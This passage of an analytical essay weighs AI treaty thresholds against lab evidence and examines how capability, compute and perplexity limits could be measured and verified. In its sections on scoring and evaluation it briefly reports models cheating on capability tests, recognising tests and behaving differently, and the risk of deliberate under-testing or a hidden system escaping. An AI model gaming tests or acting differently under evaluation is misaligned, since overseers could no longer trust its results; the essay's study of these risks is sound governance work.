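Warning people about a threshold may still be useful even if nobody can locate it, because groups in the experiments gave more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none. *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2014) reports on ten more groups that played the same game without a threshold, so that a chip did nothing except pay 5 cents to each player. These groups gave an average of 49 chips, compared with 77 under an uncertain threshold and 151 under a known one.

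Theory predicts no contributions in either of the first two cases. In both, most players gave either nothing or exactly their ten cheap chips, but when a catastrophe was possible, a quarter of the players also gave some expensive chips. The extra 28 chips helped the group because every chip benefited everybody, but they did not prevent the catastrophe, which required at least 100 chips. By analogy, warnings about an AI catastrophe might reduce ordinary harms such as misuse without preventing the catastrophe itself.

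### When players can respond to one another

Barrett and Dannenberg's players chose only once, so nobody could respond to a broken pledge. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015) returned to the six-player, ten-round game and added proposals and pledges. All the groups that knew the threshold reached it. Milinski's groups, which could not communicate, had reached theirs only half the time with nearly the same stakes.

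Groups were again less successful when the threshold was uncertain. They did worst under ambiguity, when they knew neither the threshold nor how likely each possible value was. This is discouraging for AI and contrasts with the model mentioned earlier, in which ambiguity can make people more careful. Early, credible commitments helped the groups cope.

In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) repeated two versions of this experiment and added an early warning. Their 240 participants came from the campus of the University of Western Australia and played in groups of six. Each had $40, and the members of a group that missed the threshold lost 90 per cent of what they had left. In three of the four versions, the players at first knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. In two of those, an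 unexpected announcement before the sixth round narrowed the range.

| Threshold | Mean total given | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The narrower warning clearly raised contributions over the last five rounds. The groups' chance of avoiding disaster rose from 42 to 61 per cent, but this increase was not statistically significant. The wider warning had no significant effect on either. Only two of the ten groups that received the narrower warning gave the $132 that would have made them safe, just $22 a head. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, and so accepted an even chance of disaster.

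Groups with no warning did much better than those in Barrett and Dannenberg's one-shot game, who had almost no chance of avoiding the loss when the threshold lay between 100 and 200. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that selfish players facing a range of $0–240 would give about $11 in total, while a group acting as one would give about $107 and accept a 56 per cent risk, because ruling out the loss would cost too much. The real groups gave $101, so free-riding accounted for very little of the large risk they still faced.

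This fits the models in which rivals can sustain restraint if they can respond quickly to each other's moves. The experiments also differed in the number of players, the stakes and the range of possible thresholds, so this is not proof. And in the groups that never received a warning, contributions fell as the game went on.

The description of the danger may matter too. At Colorado State University, groups of six students with equal funds played another version with a 50 per cent chance of loss, and reached a known target of $120 in 60 per cent of attempts. In two further versions, the risk fell steadily from 100 per cent to zero as the total rose to $120. In one, players read that $120 was a fixed target and that the chance of loss depended on how close the group came. In the other, they read that the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $120. The payoffs were identical, but players reached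 $120 in a quarter of attempts with the first description and never with the second. Negotiators might therefore do better to name a single figure as their limit, even if scientists can give only a range.

### From the laboratory to AI

The one-shot games provide the best evidence that a known threshold could make an AI agreement self-enforcing. The players were anonymous, chose in secret and faced no penalty for breaking a promise except the catastrophe itself. When they knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups still avoided the catastrophe, because fear of the loss was enough to make them cooperate without inspectors.

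But players in these games won no prize for crossing the threshold, and a fairly small one could have changed the result. With a known threshold, a player who gave nothing instead of 15 chips lost €9.75 on balance, so a private prize of €10 for giving nothing would have made cheating worthwhile. In the groups facing a threshold between 145 and 155, a bonus of 56 cents for each expensive chip withheld would have been enough. A state that expects a first-mover advantage from AI may see that advantage as such a prize, and as a much larger one relative to its losses.

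Experiments in which players take from a common pool are a little more like a race. Players ask for shares of a resource of uncertain size, and if their requests exceed the total, everyone gets nothing. Barrett and Dannenberg, who reviewed this work, report that when the size is more uncertain, people overestimate it and ask for more. The effect was significant only for large increases in uncertainty. An AI developer that treated uncertainty in the same way would overestimate how far it could go before the danger began. But in these games too, a player gains only if the group stays within the limit.

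In most of these games, players can also make up for one another's shortfalls, as the rich players did in the unequal groups that succeeded. In AI, extra restraint by one party may not make up for a lack of restraint by another.

Most of the players were students who risked losing a few tens of euros or dollars of the experimenters' money and decided for themselves, whereas governments decide through negotiators who answer to others. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), 630 German students played variants of Milinski's game. In one variant, the players chose representatives, and they picked people who used extortion to make others cooperate. Such representatives might help or hurt in talks between nuclear-armed states, which can walk away from an extortionate offer.

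The small number of groups is another reason for caution. With ten groups per version, eight successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 44 to 97 per cent. The contrast between known and very uncertain thresholds is better supported because it has appeared in several experiments in Germany, Australia and the United States.

Finally, the players never had to decide whether to believe in the threshold. The experimenter told everyone the same number or range, they all knew the others had heard it, and they really did lose the money if the group fell short. Governments considering an AI agreement would have to get their estimate from researchers who disagree or from companies with a stake in the answer, and each would have to judge whether its rivals believed the estimate.

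## Whether developers' capability thresholds can be measured

Researchers told every player in the laboratory games where the threshold for catastrophe was, but nobody can do that for AI. The nearest substitutes are the capability thresholds in companies' safety frameworks. Some people now want to base shared limits on these, although they don't mark the point at which a catastrophe begins. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes that developers pass agreed capability thresholds only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the same day for blocking models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

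A threshold would have to meet more requirements in a treaty than in a company's own policy. The treaty's members would have to agree on one definition, and two teams testing the same model should get the same result, preferably before the model crosses the threshold. Members would also need to know how the threshold relates to a catastrophe. And a rival should be able to check the result without trusting the developer.

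### From a threat to a safeguard

A safety framework starts with a threat scenario, such as criminals using a model to shut down a power grid. The developer works out what capabilities a model would need to make the scenario realistic, and sets its capability threshold there. It then tests its models, and senior staff judge from the results whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company adds safeguards.

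OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High model could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, while a Critical model could open up new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. A group of company leaders recommends which safeguards to require.

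OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can, "without human intervention", find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit is a way to break in through a flaw that the software's makers don't know about.) A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI published the document on 7 August 2026 to announce that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was about to finish. It based that judgement on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments.

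On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was the first to reach the Critical threshold. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these protections might block legitimate work by mistake. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers a second Critical model, built specifically to find and exploit security flaws.

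### The same danger in different words

Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with novel ones (CB-2). It judged that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber level if it gives attackers enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

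OpenAI's cyber threshold thus depends on what a model can do alone, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much the model helps attackers. A model could meet OpenAI's definition but not Google DeepMind's if defenders had the same model and used it to fix the flaws first. OpenAI uses both approaches, since its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the cyber danger as enabling large-scale attacks, for example by making them much easier for malicious people to carry out.

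Small changes of wording can matter too. The formal definition of Critical requires a model to develop exploits "without human intervention", but when OpenAI announced its decision on Astra, it described a model that works "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed a person's help once a day would fit the announcement but might not fit the definition. This makes little difference to a company deciding how carefully to guard its own model, but two governments accusing each other of cheating would argue about it for months, and also about how many systems count as "many".

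Scientists from China and the West did agree on some common wording in March 2024. One of the red lines in their statement is that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. One could argue either way about whether Astra has crossed it, because OpenAI's definition concerns the systems a model can break into and doesn't mention losses.

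A company can also change its own rules. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it needed to go beyond its current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite. In 2025, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included some commitment to pause if a model passed a threshold and the company could not make it safe. Anthropic dropped its pledge in a revision of February 2026. That November, it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, but Amodei, who wanted a higher standard of safety, said that no particular incident or concern had prompted the delay. A rival could not have predicted that decision from a published threshold.

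### One model, three measurements

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, summarises a model's ability in a single number called the time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Such a number looks much better suited to a treaty than a paragraph about hardened systems.

However, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. If a treaty banned models with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be allowed under one scoring method and banned under the other two, although nobody disputed what the model had done in the tests.

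It isn't obvious how a treaty should score a model that cheats on a capability test. The model hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have succeeded without cheating, and finding a way around the rules takes some skill. Negotiators could agree on scoring rules in advance, but they would have to revise them whenever a model found a way to cheat that they hadn't anticipated.

### Proving that a model cannot do something

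It is much easier to prove that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. OpenAI reported that its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity. Mozilla could examine the flaws itself, so nobody has to trust OpenAI's tests to believe that the model can find them.

A state that complies with a treaty has to show that its model can't do something. Suppose a model tries to break into a system 100 times and fails every time. It might still have a 3 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt, because a model with that chance would fail 100 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, 1,000 more attempts would produce about 30 successes on average. More tests would reduce the uncertainty about this system, but not about other systems, better tools or cleverer instructions. OpenAI's statement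 in August that it could not rule out Critical capability reflects this difficulty. OpenAI would have been in breach on 7 August under a treaty that required members to rule out the capability, but not until September under one that required proof of the capability to establish a breach.

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Some models can recognise a test, and may behave differently when they do. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki expects that models will become more aware of tests and that methods for auditing them will get worse. If he is right, a good test result will become weaker evidence of safety as models improve.

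A treaty would also give some developers a reason to test less thoroughly. A company normally has good reason to bring out everything its model can do, because it wants the model to score well. But if the model were close to a treaty limit, the company would want a low score, and could get one by putting less effort into drawing out the model's abilities.

### Finding out after the fact

A developer learns most of what a model can do after training it. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but it discovered that Astra might be Critical after much of that development was over. It then paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. These precautions were sensible but could not cover the weeks or months in which the model had been developing the ability that might make it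 Critical.

A lower threshold can give some warning. OpenAI had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, so it knew that a Critical one might come next. Such a warning is useful only if models don't improve so much between tests that one passes the higher threshold before the next test. If a threshold only triggers ordinary safeguards, learning a few weeks late that a model has crossed it may be tolerable. If the threshold marks the point of catastrophe, crossing it might kill everyone before the result could be published.

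### What experts want from a threshold

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). It ran in September and October 2024, and 166 of the 379 people invited took part.

They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can affect how people set thresholds (1.54). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set them alone (−1.43). They also wanted thresholds that governments can enforce (1.46) and that are the same across countries (1.14).

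So these experts wanted much the same things that a treaty would need, but doubted that current methods could provide them. They agreed that the limitations of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate (1.21), and that it is unclear which safeguards are adequate for a given level of capability (1.13). Respondents from companies were less worried about the tests than the others (0.67 against 1.46). They were also less keen on telling an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33).

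The survey is limited as evidence, partly because it included no direct question about whether thresholds are a good idea. About two thirds of the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada, so we can't infer from their answers what China would accept. The respondents also answered two years before OpenAI had to decide about Astra.

Schuett and colleagues compared four types of threshold. They define a capability threshold as including the safeguards that would make the capability acceptable. The third column gives the average agreement that each type of threshold should exist.

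| Type | What defines it | Agreement | When a developer can know the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | What a model can do, and which safeguards would be adequate | 1.13 | Mostly after training |
| Red line | An ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | 1.01 | Mostly after training |
| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of harm | 1.07 | When someone can estimate both reliably |
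| Compute threshold | The amount of calculation used in training | 0.28 | Before training |

Risk thresholds fit treaty theory best, because a state deciding whether to defect cares about the probability of a catastrophe and the size of the loss. Nuclear power and aviation use such thresholds. But the experts agreed that nobody has reliable methods for estimating AI risks (1.23), and on average they neither supported nor opposed a strict rule against releasing a model that exceeds a risk threshold (0.00). Without an agreed probability, two states can't agree on whether one of them has exceeded the threshold.

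The experts were least enthusiastic about compute thresholds, which are the easiest to measure. They agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a model is unacceptably dangerous (1.20), but that it might identify models that deserve a closer look (0.68). Governments have used compute for the latter purpose. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for general-purpose models with systemic risks, and a US executive order, since rescinded, placed requirements on companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶.

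### What compute makes measurable

A stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team wants to halt the development of superintelligence until someone can build it safely. The team's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the compute limits in its draft agreement, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, get approval in advance and accept monitoring.

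The team would have preferred to limit capability directly, but it chose compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, using only the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run. By MIRI's figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same speed, they would reach 10²² in about a week. A developer could hardly cross the upper limit by accident. Two honest inspectors with the same records should get nearly the same total, although experts haven't fully settled which calculations to count.

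Compute therefore does well on definition, repeatability and timing. Inspectors can also monitor chips, though MIRI admits that they probably couldn't reliably monitor a cluster as small as 16 chips. The main weakness of compute is that it becomes a less reliable indicator of danger as algorithms and data improve.

MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold every year, and suspects that it now falls faster. At the threefold rate, after one year a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that used the algorithms available when the agreement began. After a little over four years, it would match one of 10²⁶ FLOP. By then, a developer could also stay below 10²² FLOP, where it needn't declare anything, and build a model that would have needed 10²⁴ at the start.

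To keep the permitted capability constant, the members would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year, to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two.

MIRI's draft would also restrict research on algorithms to slow this progress, and it would let members change the limits. But the agreement would take an estimated one to two years to come into force, and algorithms would keep improving until then. MIRI acknowledges that its limits are a gamble, since nobody knows how much compute it would take to build superintelligence.

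### A number that follows the algorithms

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed a measure that would count better algorithms as progress. As Mint's *Explained* describes it, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until people could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *n* tokens

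log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

A lower score means better predictions. OpenAI published scores for its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. The third column in the table converts each score into the probability that the model typically gave to the right token (a geometric average), assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

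| Log-perplexity | Model | Probability of the right token | What the models could newly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | Reason usefully in steps |
| 0.76 | A 2026 model | 47% | Solve long-standing problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | Models to come | 50–51% | Unknown |

The score improves smoothly, but the abilities seem to appear suddenly. Pachocki accepts that nobody could easily have predicted which ability would appear at which score. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Negotiators could therefore write a threshold of 0.70 into a treaty without knowing whether the danger begins at 0.75, at 0.65 or at no particular score.

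Perplexity has some advantages over both compute and capability tests. A better algorithm lowers perplexity even when compute stays the same. A developer can also track perplexity during pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and could stop training as perplexity approached a limit.

But perplexity misses whatever developers add after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores despite being almost three years apart. In that time OpenAI improved its models mostly by training them further and teaching them to reason at length. A treaty based on perplexity would have counted very little of this progress.

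No model can predict text perfectly, so the score has a floor, but nobody knows how low it is. Pachocki expects that near this floor, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger gains in intelligence. An error of 0.01 would then matter most in the range where states could least tolerate it.

Rivals can't yet check the figures either. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders can't verify scores that come from OpenAI's internal code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no comparable figures from other companies. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief says different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different mixtures of data.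 A neutral body could solve part of the problem by testing every model on the same secret text and scoring it per character, though a model trained mainly on novels would still do badly on computer code.

Pachocki has not set a first limit. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that he has also not specified the safety milestone developers would have to reach, how it would be measured or who would verify it. OpenAI later accepted that interpreting shared standards will always take some judgement. A developer would then have to stop at an exact number, but whether it could continue would depend on someone's judgement.

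### An exact limit carries no penalty of its own

Even if negotiators solved all these measurement problems and set a limit of exactly 10²⁴ FLOP that everyone could check precisely, the agreement wouldn't enforce itself as Barrett's does. The catastrophe beyond the threshold deters the countries in his model, but slightly exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP wouldn't cause a catastrophe.

By MIRI's figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both exceed the proposed treaty's limit, yet MIRI doesn't consider even today's most advanced models dangerous in the way the treaty is meant to prevent. A state that secretly trained another DeepSeek-R1 with the same methods would use about four times the permitted compute and run almost no risk of causing the catastrophe that the treaty exists to prevent.

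MIRI deliberately set the limit low, comparing the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. That is good advice for a single developer, but when two rivals each want to be ahead, a limit well below the dangerous threshold leaves room for either to exceed the limit without reaching the threshold.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that the catastrophe threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP on a logarithmic scale. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a state that used ten times that much would run no risk of catastrophe. If the limit were 10²⁶, a state that used twice that much would run a risk of about 7.5 per cent, because a doubling is about 0.30 of a tenfold step and the range spans four such steps. This risk would deter the state if the loss from a catastrophe were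 more than about 13 times its gain from doubling. But to create that deterrent, the members would have to permit a hundred times as much compute and give up their entire safety margin.

Another weakness of capability thresholds is that they burden a developer only when somebody, at present the developer itself, declares that a model has reached one. A catastrophe, by contrast, would happen whether or not anyone admitted to having crossed the threshold. The burden of a declaration can be considerable. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computation needed to run the monitored models. It declared Astra Critical anyway, so a company may report honestly even when the burden is heavy, but a government would have much more to lose by admitting that it had broken a treaty.

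### What a clear line can still do

Defenders of exact limits can reply that a treaty can deter small violations that do little harm in themselves, as long as other members punish them. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a rival's quick response deters even a nearly harmless first step. This works only if the rival can recognise the step, which a clear line makes easier.

Suppose two states ban models that can break into "many" hardened systems, and one of them builds a model that can break into twelve. If the other state responds by racing, each can accuse the other of breaking the agreement first, because the agreement doesn't define "many". If the agreement instead limited training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, a proven run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would clearly violate it, even though the limit may be a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

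A clear threshold can also help states expect restraint from each other, which they need in a coordination game. OpenAI complained in its November statement that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. In September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A company that could compare its rivals' positions with a common threshold would know whether it was pausing alone. The students in Colorado likewise did better with a fixed target than with a range.

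This reply is partly persuasive, but it changes the claim. States would now comply because they feared one another's reactions, and those reactions would have to be both likely and damaging enough to deter violations. If a violation is nearly harmless, the other members may prefer to protest and keep to the agreement. Restarting a dangerous race to punish an extra 10 per cent of compute would hurt them too, so a state might expect to go unpunished. It could then try another 10 per cent. Members could avoid this by agreeing in advance on smaller penalties, such as the trade restrictions that Barrett recommends.

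The agreement's members would also have to keep the threshold meaningful without constantly renegotiating the agreement. A compute limit has to fall as algorithms improve, or it becomes less safe, while OpenAI wants capability limits that can change as confidence in safety techniques increases. Each revision would give a dissatisfied member a chance to ask for better terms. A fixed limit would avoid those arguments but would gradually stop restricting what the members meant it to restrict.

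## How verification and detection delay affect stability

A state can react only to violations it knows about. Verification, meaning anything that gives one party better grounds to believe that another is keeping the rules, therefore serves two purposes in an AI agreement. It assures each state that its rivals are holding back, so that the states settle on restraint instead of racing. It also exposes a violation early enough that the violator gains little. A method can serve one purpose without serving the other. A two-year audit, for example, could prove that a rival had kept the rules, but a violator would have two years to gain a lead before the audit exposed it.

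### Reassuring a rival

US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether to pause dangerous AI development, partly because China might not pause as well (reprinted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). A key aim of MIRI's draft agreement is to assure each country that the other would also pause (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

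Even a fairly poor inspection can reassure a country enough that it holds back. In the RAND example, a country holds back only if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that its rival will too. Suppose it puts that chance at 30 per cent, and an inspection would catch a cheating rival half the time. If the inspectors find nothing, its estimate rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46 per cent, and it holds back. An inspection that caught a cheating rival 36 per cent of the time would have been just enough to change its decision.

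Assurance has to be mutual. If one state learns through spying that its rival is holding back, the rival may not know this and may still expect a race. A joint inspection with the same finding helps more, because each side knows what the other has learned.

### How good a cheat's chances can be

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, work out when exposing a cheat is enough to deter it. (These guarantees would come from a tamper-resistant processor fitted to an AI chip, which could prove what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules.) In their model, two powers already have an agreement, and each can keep to it or secretly break it. Once one power discovers that the other has cheated, both race. Three quantities decide whether cheating pays:

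- *U*, the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, where continued cooperation counts as 1
- *d*, the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe
- *p*, the probability that the state that cheats first wins the race, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. Cheating therefore brings *U* only if the cheat wins and no catastrophe happens, and the agreement holds if

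*U*(1 − *d*)*p* < 1

The speed of detection affects *p*, the cheater's chance of winning. This is roughly even if the rival notices immediately, and it rises the longer the cheating goes unnoticed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that *U* is at most 1.5 and *d* at least 0.1, which gives their result that the agreement holds if *p* is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 0.74. The table shows results for other inputs.

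| Value of winning, *U* | Risk of catastrophe, *d* | Agreement holds if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Since *p* lies between about 0.5 and 1, verification makes a difference only if *U*(1 − *d*) is between 1 and 2. Below 1, cheating wouldn't be worthwhile even if nobody ever noticed, while above 2 it would be worthwhile even if the rival noticed at once. In the main example the product is 1.35, so whether cheating is worthwhile depends on verification. If winning were worth four times as much as cooperation, with a 10 per cent risk, the product would be 3.6 and no amount of verification would make the agreement stable. Aarne and Petrie think *U* would be between 2 and 10 for states that value extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount,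 and close to 1 for states that are content with what they have.

The paper also claims that if *d* is greater than 1/*U*, cooperation is stable whatever the cheat's chances. But its own inequality gives a bound of 1 − 1/*U*. For *U* = 1.5, the correct bound is 0.33, so the paper's 0.67 is too strict. For *U* = 4, the correct bound is 0.75, but the paper's formula gives 0.25, so the last row of the table would wrongly count as safe. The mistake doesn't affect the main example.

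A more important weakness is the assumption that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. In the first row there is no risk of catastrophe, yet the agreement still holds up to 0.67, because a state that races might lose everything to its rival. The 10 per cent risk raises that limit by only 0.07. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to other humans than to AI. If losing to a rival were worth 0.5, the limit in the main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.61. With no risk of catastrophe, the limit would be 0.5, so all the room for late detection would come from fear of catastrophe.

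The condition also helps show which states would join. On the main example's figures, a leading state with an 80 per cent chance of winning outside the agreement would refuse, since racing would be worth 0.8 × 1.35 = 1.08 to it and joining would be worth 1. The other state could persuade it to join by offering concessions worth more than 0.08.

Hardware that enforces rules isn't necessarily better for stability than hardware that only reports violations. Enforcement would prevent most cheating, but a state that found a way around it would race against a rival whose chips still obeyed the rules, so *p* would be higher. If the hardware only reported violations, the rival could respond quickly, but both states would have plenty of unrestricted chips and any race would start suddenly.

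### How much delay an agreement can survive

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* measures the effect of delay by extending the pacing model. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm hide its newest capabilities for a fixed time *L*, after which it deploys them and its rival sees them. A firm that starts racing can therefore build a lead before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead because both then advance at the same speed.

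*P*(0) is the payoff if both firms pace forever, and *B*(*L*) is the payoff from racing against a rival that keeps pacing for a delay *L* before racing too. Both are measured per unit of current profit. When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, pacing can last if and only if *B*(*L*) is no greater than *P*(0). Pacing cannot last with any delay when the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it can last with any delay when the hazard is above the upper one.

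If the hazard above the safety threshold is a constant *λ*, the formulas simplify to

*P*(0) = 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

*B*(*L*) = (1 − exp(−*aL*))/*a* + exp(−*aL*)/(*a* + *β*(1 − *g*)), where *a* = *r* − *α* + *βg* + *λ*

Here *r* is the rate at which firms discount future profits. For example, if *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, then *P*(0) is 0.4 and the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The longest tolerable delay is the value of *L* at which *B*(*L*) equals 0.4.

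| Hazard | Longest tolerable delay | Lead gained in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 or more | Any | Any |

The longest detection delay that still deters cheating shrinks quickly as the hazard falls, because at the top of the range most of the deterrence comes from fear of the disaster. At a hazard of 0.9, a cheat who was never caught would get 0.417, barely more than the 0.4 from pacing, so even late discovery deters cheating. At 0.6, an uncaught cheat would get 0.476, so only prompt discovery does.

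These delays can't be used to set treaty deadlines, because they are in the model's time units, which don't correspond to any particular number of months. If a unit were a year, the longest delay would be about seven months at a hazard of 0.9 and one month at 0.6. But a firm above the threshold would then face a 59 per cent chance of disaster each year at the higher hazard, or 45 per cent at the lower, and would value a profit due in a year at only 5 per cent of the same profit today.

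Whistleblowers and spies expose cheating at unpredictable times, which can be modeled as the same small risk of exposure at every moment. At a hazard of 0.9, the average wait before exposure can be as long as 1.38 time units, because some cheats are caught early and lose most of their gain. At 0.6, irregular exposure helps very little, and the average wait can be no longer than about 0.10.

Racing by both firms remains an equilibrium in this version of the model however short the detection delay, so each firm still needs assurance that the other won't race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company.

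In the model, a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. A real developer could use a hidden system to speed up its own research, which would make any given detection delay more valuable to a cheat. The system might also escape or do damage before deployment, and a developer that feared this would have more reason not to cheat.

### What inspectors can see

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared computing is what its owner claims and checking that nobody is doing any large-scale computing in secret. These checks work much better for some of the five things an agreement might try to verify than for others.

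| Target | What inspectors observe | How quickly | What may stay hidden | Ready today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | Production, sales and the chips themselves | At the factory for new chips, after a count for old ones | Smuggled chips and untraced old ones | Counting is, given access; secure remote tracking is not |
| Data centres | Buildings, cooling equipment and power use | Once images or records reveal a site | Small or disguised sites | Yes, for large sites |
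| Training compute | What known chips are doing | Almost at once, if monitors are in place | Work on unknown chips, disguised work | Inspectors are; most automatic checks are not |
| Model evaluations | How a model performs in tests | After the developer hands over the model | Other models, abilities that the tests miss | Partly |
| Research and algorithms | Code, experiments and staff | When a review finds something or someone talks | Ideas and small experiments | Interviews, whistleblowing and spying are; much else is not |

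New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million existing advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect much of the remainder to be traceable, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

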